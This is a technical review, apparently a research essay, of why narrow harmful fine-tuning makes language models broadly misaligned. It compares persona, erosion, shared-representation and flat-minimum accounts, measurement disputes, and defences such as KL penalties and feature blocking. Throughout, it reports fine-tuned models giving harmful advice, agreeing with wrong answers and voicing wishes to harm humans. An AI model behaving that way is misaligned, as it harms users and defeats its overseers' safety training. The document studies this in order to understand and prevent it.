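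Cullen and colleagues found nearly the opposite for addition modulo 53, using networks whose units square their inputs. Averaged over 100 runs, both the LLC and the trace peaked before the networks generalised, then fell as test accuracy rose. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC (a measure of complexity) kept falling while the trace (a measure of sharpness) began to rise.

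## What it means for narrow data to teach a broad behaviour

The argument from noise ends with a claim about breadth, meaning how far a behaviour spreads beyond the training task, rather than about test generalisation. Researchers can't measure breadth from results on the training task, so they have to test for it separately and rule out several changes that could be mistaken for it. Most explanations of the spread don't depend on flat minima.

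### Breadth as a relation between two rates

Suppose three models have trained on bad medical advice and now give harmful answers at these rates:

| Model | Medical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 45% | 15% |

Suppose also that A and B give the same probability to every possible answer to every medical question. The test loss is

$$L_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

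where $D$ is the distribution of medical questions $x$ and answers $y$ behind the training data, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Nothing in this formula depends on other questions, so A and B have exactly the same test loss, although A is narrow and B is broad.

The out-of-domain rate isn't enough by itself to measure breadth either. Model C gives fewer harmful answers than B outside medicine, but it also gives fewer within medicine. In both models, the out-of-domain rate is a third of the in-domain rate. A change in training that produced C instead of B would have weakened the behaviour without making it narrower. Testing for an effect on breadth requires comparing out-of-domain rates between models with similar in-domain rates.

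The two rates do differ in real training, as Schreiber and Goldstein's early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint showed. In all seven of their runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned at least 75% of the insecure-coding skill (93% on average, and up to 100%) by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. Misalignment could have increased slightly by then without being detected, but most of it appeared after the models had learned most of the skill.

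Deciding what counts as out of domain also takes some care. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, require both the question and the harmful content to lie outside the training domain. They sorted their test questions into 15 subject areas and left out any that matched the training data, such as requests for malware when the model had trained on insecure code. The answers need checking too, because a model trained on risky financial advice may give more of it in response to a general-looking question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore used a language model to label each answer as inside or outside the training domain, and counted only those outside.

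### Forgetting, incoherence and style

Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so a model may misbehave on many subjects without having learned anything broad from its data. A copy of the model trained on the same prompts with good answers controls for this. Domingues and colleagues trained such copies for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no increase in misalignment.

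However, good answers are also less unusual than bad ones, and unusual training data may cause some misalignment even when the content is harmless. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological answers. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were misaligned. An out-of-domain misalignment rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data taught a broad lesson.

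A model can also give dangerous answers because training has damaged its coherence or ability, so researchers score coherence separately and run ordinary tests of ability. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models, and the share of coherent answers fell in all of them, by as much as 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. Ministral-3-14B became the most misaligned, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so lost ability may explain part of its score. Discarding incoherent answers helps, but if half of a model's answers are incoherent, the misalignment rate describes only the other half.

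A change of style is harder to rule out. A model fine-tuned to write database queries might answer a worried user with a query, and a judge might call that harmful. Researchers can control for this by fine-tuning on a harmless dataset with the same format, length and tone. Style can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues suspect that their insecure-code models scored lower for misalignment than their bad-advice models partly because they often replied with code, which the grader didn't count as misaligned.

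### Disputes about measurement

In most studies, a second language model, called the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

The effect doesn't depend on a handful of prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 out-of-domain prompts to test models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. The choice of questions can still change the rate a great deal, as the drop from 20% to 6% in the original experiment showed. Critics object that studies use too few questions, and Gupta and colleagues note that many use about 50 and some fewer than ten.

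Domingues and colleagues checked what the original eight questions miss by comparing them with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each behaviour they measured the shift

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of the behaviour before or after fine-tuning. A shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore gives the same shift, 0.5, as a rise from 0% to 50%, which matters for deception because its rate was already high before fine-tuning.

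Across 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so it is a decent guide to the overall amount of misalignment, but it doesn't reliably show which kind. Two models with the same eight-question rate typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, four times what chance differences between test items would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% on the eight questions but had an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training with two different batch sizes could likewise produce the same eight-question rate but different behaviours.

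The judge is another source of disagreement. Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The threshold rule can matter because judges give some scores more often than others. The judge in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gave only about ten different alignment scores. Gupta and colleagues also criticise judge prompts worded with concern that an answer may be harmful, since this could bias the judge towards finding harm.

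Other results are more reassuring. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), alignment scores from two newer judges each had a correlation of about 0.95 with GPT-4o's, although one of the two classed fewer answers as misaligned, and judges can agree and still be wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the threshold from 50 to 90 and found that the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but differences between models in one study, with the same judge and threshold, are more trustworthy.

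A difference in response length confounded one set of experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples realigned the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and they report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in the good answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated themselves. It doesn't explain why bad advice caused misalignment in the first place.

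A low out-of-domain rate can also be misleading, because a model that looks narrow may be broad under the right conditions. Cues from the training prompts exposed misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' educational-code models, and in models that had passed the standard questions after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

### The persona account

According to the persona account, a language model represents what kind of author is writing, because authors in its pretraining text tend to have consistent traits. Bad answers in one domain are evidence of a bad author, who would behave badly in other domains too.

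A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a careful author writes insecure code in 1% of replies to ordinary requests and a reckless one in 50%. Each insecure reply multiplies the odds that the author is reckless by 50. Even if the odds start at one in a million, four replies make the reckless author about six times as likely as the careful one. If the user instead asks for insecure code to test a security scanner, both authors would supply it, so the reply barely changes the odds. This would explain why the educational dataset had so little effect in the original study.

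In this calculation, an author who is reckless only about code would produce the same replies as one who is reckless about everything, so training on more insecure code doesn't change their relative odds. How broadly the model's behaviour changes therefore depends on which kind of author the model gave more probability before that training, which the account has to assume.

Wang and colleagues looked for such an author inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and added each to the model's activations to see what it did. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned when they added it and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned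 models when they subtracted it. However, they had selected features for this effect, and "persona" is their interpretation of the text that activates the feature.

Nadaf tried to find the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a cautious speaker. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. In each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference as a persona subspace. These subspaces overlapped across domains about 650 times as much as random ones would. About 82% of the part they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style, so they didn't just capture style.

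Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. If $h$ is a list of activations and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this replaces $h$ with

$$h - UU^\top h$$

For example, removing the component along the first axis turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. Nadaf also applied this operation to the weight gradient, so that training couldn't change the chosen weights along the subspace.

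| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove subspace from weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
| Add subspace to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment from a random vector |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The gradient version may have failed because training can activate the persona indirectly, by changing other activations that later layers turn into persona activity. However, the two versions are not perfectly matched, since the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two.

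These are the best causal results for the persona account, but they don't show that the subspace causes breadth in particular. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations, the score for the bad behaviour in its own domain fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention prevented the behaviour altogether instead of keeping it narrow, and it may have stopped the model from representing any bad character. The two scores also came from the same alignment judgements, so they were not independent.

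All of this comes from one model, in which the usual difference between insecure and educational code didn't appear. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

### The erosion account

Giordani proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment training that had suppressed harmful behaviour already present in the pretrained model, rather than teaching the model anything new about being harmful.

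Giordani compared three versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder: the pretrained model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one test, he measured how probable each model found an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The probability was low for the aligned model, and higher and very similar for the other two. He reports the same pattern in other examples. This pattern fits the idea that fine-tuning erodes alignment, but a model that had learned a harmful persona might also give such answers a higher probability. Giordani doesn't present his gradient comparisons as definitive causal proof.

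Some other evidence also supports forgetting. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out more aligned lost more of their alignment during insecure-code training, although they caution that those models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes, in support of forgetting, that harmless data can also cause some misalignment. But harmless data cause much less, so forgetting would have to depend on the content of the data as well as the amount of training.

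The most useful control is a model with no safety training to lose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It initially scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar result in two pretrained models without later alignment training, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base. Both became significantly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code under one of two random seeds. Erosion of safety training can't explain these results, though it may add to the effect in models that have had it.

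### The shared-representation account

A simpler explanation is that the model processes some test questions much as it processes the training prompts, so changing its answers to one changes its answers to the other. If $s$ is any smooth measure of how the model answers a test question, a small SGD step on training example $i$ changes it by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla s \cdot \nabla f_i$$

The product is large when the two gradients point along the same line, which is more likely if the model represents the two prompts similarly.

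Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this similarity predicts where misalignment appears. They took 822 real user prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the closest prompts got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only −0.07 for the original models. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, but the correlation held across many layers.

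Format mattered as well as subject. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Some datasets may therefore cause more misalignment than others partly because they more closely resemble the usual test questions, which mostly ask for advice or opinions.

Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. They also found that the activation directions associated with misalignment in models trained on medical advice could be nearly unrelated to those in models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a medical-advice model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

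This is good evidence against one universal direction, but not against every version of the persona account. Fine-tuning could teach a persona that appears more readily on prompts similar to the training data. Nadaf's persona subspace was also shared between code and advice, although it came from descriptions of the speaker rather than from fine-tuned models.

Adding random tokens to a question or paraphrasing it could change how harmful the answers were, but distance hardly predicted these changes. Li and colleagues predicted them better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores on other prompts, which gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. This method can't predict harmfulness before fine-tuning because it requires the fine-tuned model's answers.

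### Which explanations need flatness

The shared-representation account doesn't depend on flatness. The formula above contains gradients but no curvature, and it applies from the first step, long before training settles in a minimum. Nadaf measured a similar product for the first Adam step. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than educational code did, and the difference was about 7% of the push they had in common. Relative to the size of the gradient, ordinary harmless chat pushed at least as hard as insecure code, so most of this early effect isn't specific to harmful data.

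The persona account doesn't need flatness either. It requires a shared representation of the author and a starting preference for authors who are consistent across subjects. Nadaf's measurements don't support the further claim that the persona offers an especially flat route to fitting the data. Moving the original model's weights along directions shared by several misaligned models raised the loss with the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and the total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. These results count against the idea that misalignment spreads because the weights can move in those directions without raising the loss. They don't settle premise 4, because it compares the broad and narrow solutions at the end of fine-tuning, while Nadaf measured directions around the starting point.

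In its simple form, erosion needs only updates that undo earlier training, but some versions depend on curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers training towards them even if the first updates avoid them. The predicted drop in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time makes the drop 16 times as large. In contrast, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes alignment as flattening the relevant geometry, and harmless fine-tuning as then concentrating sharpness in the later layers.

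If aligned behaviour occupies a sharp region, gradient noise might help push a model out of it, much as premise 2 describes. But noisy fine-tuning on harmless data would then be dangerous too, and this explanation would not require broad solutions to be flatter than narrow ones.

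## Are broad solutions flatter or simpler than narrow ones?

Premise 4 is that broad solutions to a narrow dataset are flatter than narrow ones. The usual argument is that a broad rule is simpler. "Give harmful advice" applies to every question, while "give harmful advice only on medical questions" also requires a test of the topic. If that test needs extra weights with exact values, the broad rule leaves more weights free to vary, which should make it flatter. Each step is open to doubt, and most of the relevant experiments measured behaviour rather than curvature.

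### From a simple rule to a flat minimum

An experiment that Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues describe in an Alignment Forum post shows the appeal of the argument. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2b, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. These examples fit both "agree with the user" and "agree when the user is right", but the second rule also requires checking the answer. After training, the model agreed with wrong answers more often, even on questions it answered correctly when the user hadn't proposed an answer. It did so on questions about capital cities and medical advice as well as mathematics.

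However, the effect was larger for mathematics than for the other subjects. A rule that ignored the topic would have the same effect in every subject, so "always agree" describes only part of what the model learned. The results also varied a lot between runs.

A pretrained model can already tell medical questions from others, so fine-tuning may only need to use that existing signal. This would weaken the first step of the argument, which assumes that a topic test is hard to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein's early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint also suggests that a narrow solution can be easy to reach.

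The step from simple to flat can fail too. Suppose the strength of a model's harmful behaviour is $g + cm$ on medical questions and $g$ on all others. The weight $g$ is a general habit, $m$ is a medical habit, and $c$ is the fixed strength of the model's existing signal for medical topics. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(g+cm-1)^2$. The broad solution ($g=1$, $m=0$) and the narrow one ($g=0$, $m=1/c$) both fit perfectly, and the Hessian is the same everywhere:

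$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & c^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two solutions are therefore equally flat, although the broad one uses a single weight and ignores the topic.

Training still leads to some solutions rather than others. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes $g$ and $m$ in the ratio 1 to $c$ and ends at $g = 1/(1+c^2)$. With a weak topic signal of $c = 0.5$, the behaviour is 80% as strong on other questions as on medical ones. With $c = 2$, it is 20% as strong. Gradient noise makes no difference, because the gradients of all the medical examples lie along the same line.

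The answer changes if the model has to build the topic test during fine-tuning. To represent this, we can replace $cm$ with $pq$, where $p$ detects the topic and $q$ turns the detection into harmful advice. The trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is then $1+p^2+q^2$, which is 1 at the flattest broad solution and 3 at the flattest narrow one. Label noise would slowly move the weights towards the broad solution, as premise 4 requires.

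But this holds only if the general habit takes one weight. If it also takes two weights in a row, $r$ and $s$, the trace is $r^2+s^2+p^2+q^2$, and the flattest broad and narrow solutions both have a trace of 2. The local learning coefficient is ½ in all these cases, because the loss constrains only one combination of the weights. Whether the broad solution is flatter depends on how the network implements each behaviour, and we can't tell that from the length of the rule in English.

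### Narrow solutions under added constraints

Bad medical advice contains no information about how to answer other questions, but mixing in safe answers to those questions adds it. In the first toy model, with $c = 1$, safe answers add $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2$ to the loss. Only the narrow solution still fits all the data, and the curvatures there rise from 2 and 0 to about 2.6 and 0.4. Its weights have not changed, so the extra sharpness comes from the new data. A narrow model trained on the mixed data may look sharper than a broad one even if the two are equally flat on the medical data.

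In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether such constraints can keep harmful behaviour narrow. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with LoRA on insecure code or on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security. One safeguard was a KL penalty, which adds a multiple of the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions to the loss. Another was to mix in 5% safe data, about 270 examples. They either picked these at random or left out refusals and chose examples to which earlier misaligned models gave much lower probability than the aligned model did.

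Each entry below gives the out-of-domain rate, then the in-domain rate, in percent:

| Fine-tuning data | No safeguard | KL penalty | Random safe data | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

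The runs with safe data are good evidence that narrow solutions exist and are easy to reach. The in-domain rate hardly changed, while the out-of-domain rate fell by at least three quarters. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same for all four datasets.

The KL runs are harder to interpret because the in-domain rate fell too. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, so it discouraged the behaviour that the data taught. In the toy model, such a penalty shrinks the behaviour by the same proportion on every subject. The out-of-domain rate could still fall faster, because a milder answer no longer counts as misaligned once its score rises above the judge's threshold. The penalty also blocked harmless learning. On algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, the model reached 30 to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% with the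 penalty.

Azarbal and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the KL penalty on separate alignment data, about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, the KL penalty gave a better trade-off between learning the harmful medical answers and staying safe elsewhere than mixing the same examples into the training set. Simple mixing did not prevent broad misalignment, and giving the examples enough weight to prevent it weakened the medical behaviour.

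This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues' success with a similar number of mixed-in examples. Differences in the data and the scoring may explain why. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a dataset covering many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues also got better results with a more varied set. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used the usual threshold of 30.

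A toy task suggests how the model uses the extra examples. Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then retrained it with switched colours for words about positive emotions only. Its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category corrected the answers for that word but hardly helped with others, as if the model had learned a general rule with one exception. When the added examples covered five words from that category, accuracy also improved on categories not in the added data.

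These experiments all measured only behaviour. They show that the fine-tuning data alone often lead to a broad solution and that a little more data can prevent it, but flatness is only one possible reason. The size of the weight change is another. Kaczér and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes emergent misalignment to broad solutions needing smaller updates and being more stable.

### Misalignment that returns with longer training

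If broad solutions are flatter, a model held in a narrow one might drift out of it during longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report a similar result in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 internal features that could both cause and suppress misalignment. They then added a penalty to the training loss whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model.

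After one pass through the data, the penalty reduced misalignment on unrelated questions from 40% to 21% at a moderate strength and to 2.8% at the highest strength, where 12% of answers were incoherent. The same features also worked when the bad advice came from other domains. At one setting, averaged over six domains, misalignment fell by 93% while the in-domain behaviour weakened by only about 4%.

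But with further passes, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, reaching about 32% after two passes in one run. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that freezing all the layers after layer 20, where the blocked features were, did not stop the return. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's removed the misalignment. They then searched the same layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment. Blocking these as well kept the rate lower, so the harmful behaviour was apparently now represented by different features.

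This fits premise 4, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Extra passes give training more time to lower the loss on the financial advice, which will strengthen any unblocked route to misalignment that lowers that loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured behaviour and activations, but not curvature. Distinguishing drift towards flatness from further fitting would require runs in which the loss had already stopped falling.

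### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Comparing training methods offers another test. If broad solutions are generally flatter, the preference for them should not depend much on whether training changes all the weights or only a low-rank addition. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 both ways on the same data, with a batch size of 8. For the 6,000 code examples, this took 750 updates. They used rank 32 for LoRA and tested the models on the original eight questions. These are the shares of all answers that were coherent and misaligned:

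| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (four seeds) | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code (four seeds) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice (one seed) | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice (one seed) | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Insecure code had a broad effect only under LoRA, and in only three of the four seeds. Bad medical advice had a broad effect under both methods.

The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to rank. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA with their own training program on one processor, without gradient clipping, and ran full fine-tuning with a standard program on eight processors, with clipping. To check whether this mattered, they trained LoRA with the standard program, with clipping, at both learning rates. LoRA still produced 3.5% misaligned answers at each rate,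 compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning. The check used only one seed, but it makes the training program an unlikely cause of the gap.

A bigger complication is that the fully fine-tuned model answered most questions in code. In one run, 702 of its 800 answers were code, which the scoring did not count as misaligned. With a much lower learning rate, full fine-tuning reached about the same training loss as LoRA and gave more answers in prose. Six of its 196 coherent prose answers (3%) were misaligned, compared with about 6% for LoRA. The gap may therefore be closer to twofold than tenfold, although six answers are too few for a precise estimate. However, when Drake and Eberstadt prompted a fully fine-tuned copy of the coding version of the model to reason before answering, about 90% of its answers were prose, and at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

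The models may also have differed in how well they learned the narrow task. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, 19.5% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 13.7% for a copy trained on secure code. For the LoRA models, it was 26 to 28%. These numbers come from different parts of the study and may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that full fine-tuning made the insecure coding weaker as well as narrower.

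Within LoRA, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, misalignment fell as rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models also fitted the training data better, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of learning together. The trend did not appear in versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

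Drake and Eberstadt explain these results with a "persona", a direction already present in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Moving along this direction makes insecure code more probable, so it is an easy way to lower the training loss. A low-rank update has little capacity to learn anything more specialised, so it uses the persona. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a circuit specifically for insecure code, which makes the persona redundant. Bad medical advice is already close to general misalignment, they suggest, so learning it has broad effects whatever the method. They predicted that training on it would cause broad misalignment under LoRA too, and it did.

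To test the shortcut idea, they measured the slope of the training loss along the persona direction. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 before fine-tuning and about −0.004 after full fine-tuning, so moving towards the persona would have lowered the loss at first but had almost no effect by the end. The initial slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the initial benefit was not specific to insecure code. Across four fully fine-tuned models, ranking the datasets by final slope gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate. But four models are a small sample, and a slope measured after training may be a result of the misalignment rather than a cause.

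Two further tests examined the weights directly:

- **Weight norm.** Drake and Eberstadt penalised the squared distance from the starting weights during full fine-tuning on insecure code. If the broad solution were the smaller change, a strong penalty should have favoured it. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, while the insecure-coding rate fell from 9.9% to zero.
- **Rank.** They took the weight change from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice and kept only its largest components. Misalignment returned gradually as they kept more, and approached its full rate at 256 components per matrix. This broad solution was therefore not a simple low-rank change.

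Each test used a single seed. The results count against the idea that broad solutions are always simpler, at least when simpler means a smaller or lower-rank update. They don't settle premise 4, because Drake and Eberstadt did not measure curvature. The shortcut account doesn't depend on a difference in flatness. In the toy model, the shortcut amounts to freezing the medical weight $m$, so that training can use only the general habit $g$.

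### Shared directions between broad models

Models that became misaligned after training on different datasets might share a region of weight space, and if that region is large, it could be a flat basin. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the weight changes from training on different narrow datasets and found that they pointed in relatively similar directions and overlapped in lower-dimensional subspaces.

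They also tested the models in between. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights after training on two different datasets, the interpolated models are

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_1 + \alpha\,w_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The interpolated models stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. In a toy version, each model has a general habit $g$ and separate habits for medicine and code. Interpolating between two broad models, each with $g = 1$, leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the two models are instead narrow, one for each subject, the midpoint has half the medical habit and half the code habit. The interpolation result therefore suggests that the misaligned models share a general component.

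It provides much weaker evidence about flatness. The path runs between two broad solutions, so it allows no comparison with a narrow one. Both models also started from the same pretrained weights, and if neither moved far, the models between them might work well regardless of what the two had learned. Arturi and colleagues report directions in weight space and behaviour along the path, but not curvature.

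The amount of sharing may also depend on how it is measured. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions in activations after training on code and on medical, financial and sports advice. The financial and sports directions had a raw similarity of 0.57, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This fell to 0.04 after they corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others. After the same correction, code and medicine had the largest overlap, at 0.27. High raw similarity can therefore reflect the general shape of a model's activations instead of a shared harmful behaviour. It is less clear whether the same problem affects comparisons between weight changes.

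### Why widely shared computations can look sharp

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against premise 4. It found that in ordinary language models, computations shared across many inputs lie in high-curvature directions, while memorised items lie in low-curvature ones. If broad misalignment works through widely shared computations, it should involve sharp rather than flat directions.

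The full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back, over about 20 million tokens of text. If $A$ and $G$ are the covariance matrices of these two sets of numbers, the curvature matrix is approximately

$$F \approx G \otimes A$$

Each eigenvector of $G$, paired with an eigenvector of $A$, gives one direction in which the weight matrix can change. The product of their eigenvalues is the curvature in that direction.

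They then compared how strongly these directions in OLMo-2 7B respond to passages that the model could recite from its training data and to ordinary passages that it could not. In one layer, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text did. An image classifier trained with some wrong labels, which it could learn only by memorising, showed the same pattern.

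Averaging explains why this looks like the opposite of earlier findings that the loss on memorised examples is sharply curved. Suppose a model has memorised each of 1,000 training examples using a separate direction in weight space. Each example's loss has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and zero along the other examples' directions. The model also has one shared computation, and every example's loss has a curvature of 1 along its direction.

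| Direction | Curvature on one example that uses it | Curvature averaged over 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One memorised item | 100 | 0.1 |
| Shared computation | 1 | 1 |

For a single example, the memorised direction is a hundred times sharper than the shared one. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, it is ten times flatter, because the other 999 don't depend on it. The largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian therefore belongs to the shared computation. But the trace sums the curvature in all directions, and the 1,000 memorised directions contribute 100 to it, while the shared one contributes 1. A model that memorises a lot can thus be sharp by the trace even though each memorised item lies in a flat direction.

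The same reasoning applies to broad and narrow habits. Suppose a general habit affects the model's answers on all text, and a medical habit affects only the 1% that concerns medicine. If the loss is equally sensitive to both habits wherever they are active, the general habit has 100 times the curvature when averaged over all text. By this measure, the broad solution involves the sharper direction, contrary to premise 4.

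But fine-tuning averages over different examples. When every example is a medical question, both habits are active on every example, and the difference disappears. The argument from noise depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, because that is the loss whose gradients contain the noise. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on pretraining text and did not compare broad and narrow fine-tuned models, so their results undermine the intuition behind premise 4 more than the premise itself.

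Other findings also link breadth to shared computations. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained on a synthetic dataset learned bad behaviour in one domain. This behaviour spread further to other domains when the original model had learned the task better. One suggested explanation is that a model uses the same computations across domains for tasks it has learned well. The correlation was strong but rests on only six points, and the study measured only behaviour. Nadaf measured curvature and found that directions shared by several misaligned models were sharper than random ones, which also fits Merullo and colleagues' account.

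The choice of text also affects what counts as a basin in a language model. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of a model's weights, which moves the weights far in many directions. The model recited far less memorised text and got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning largely survived and sometimes improved. A wide basin of good reasoning can therefore contain models that have lost many narrower abilities, and an estimate of local volume will also depend on the inputs researchers use to define the basin.

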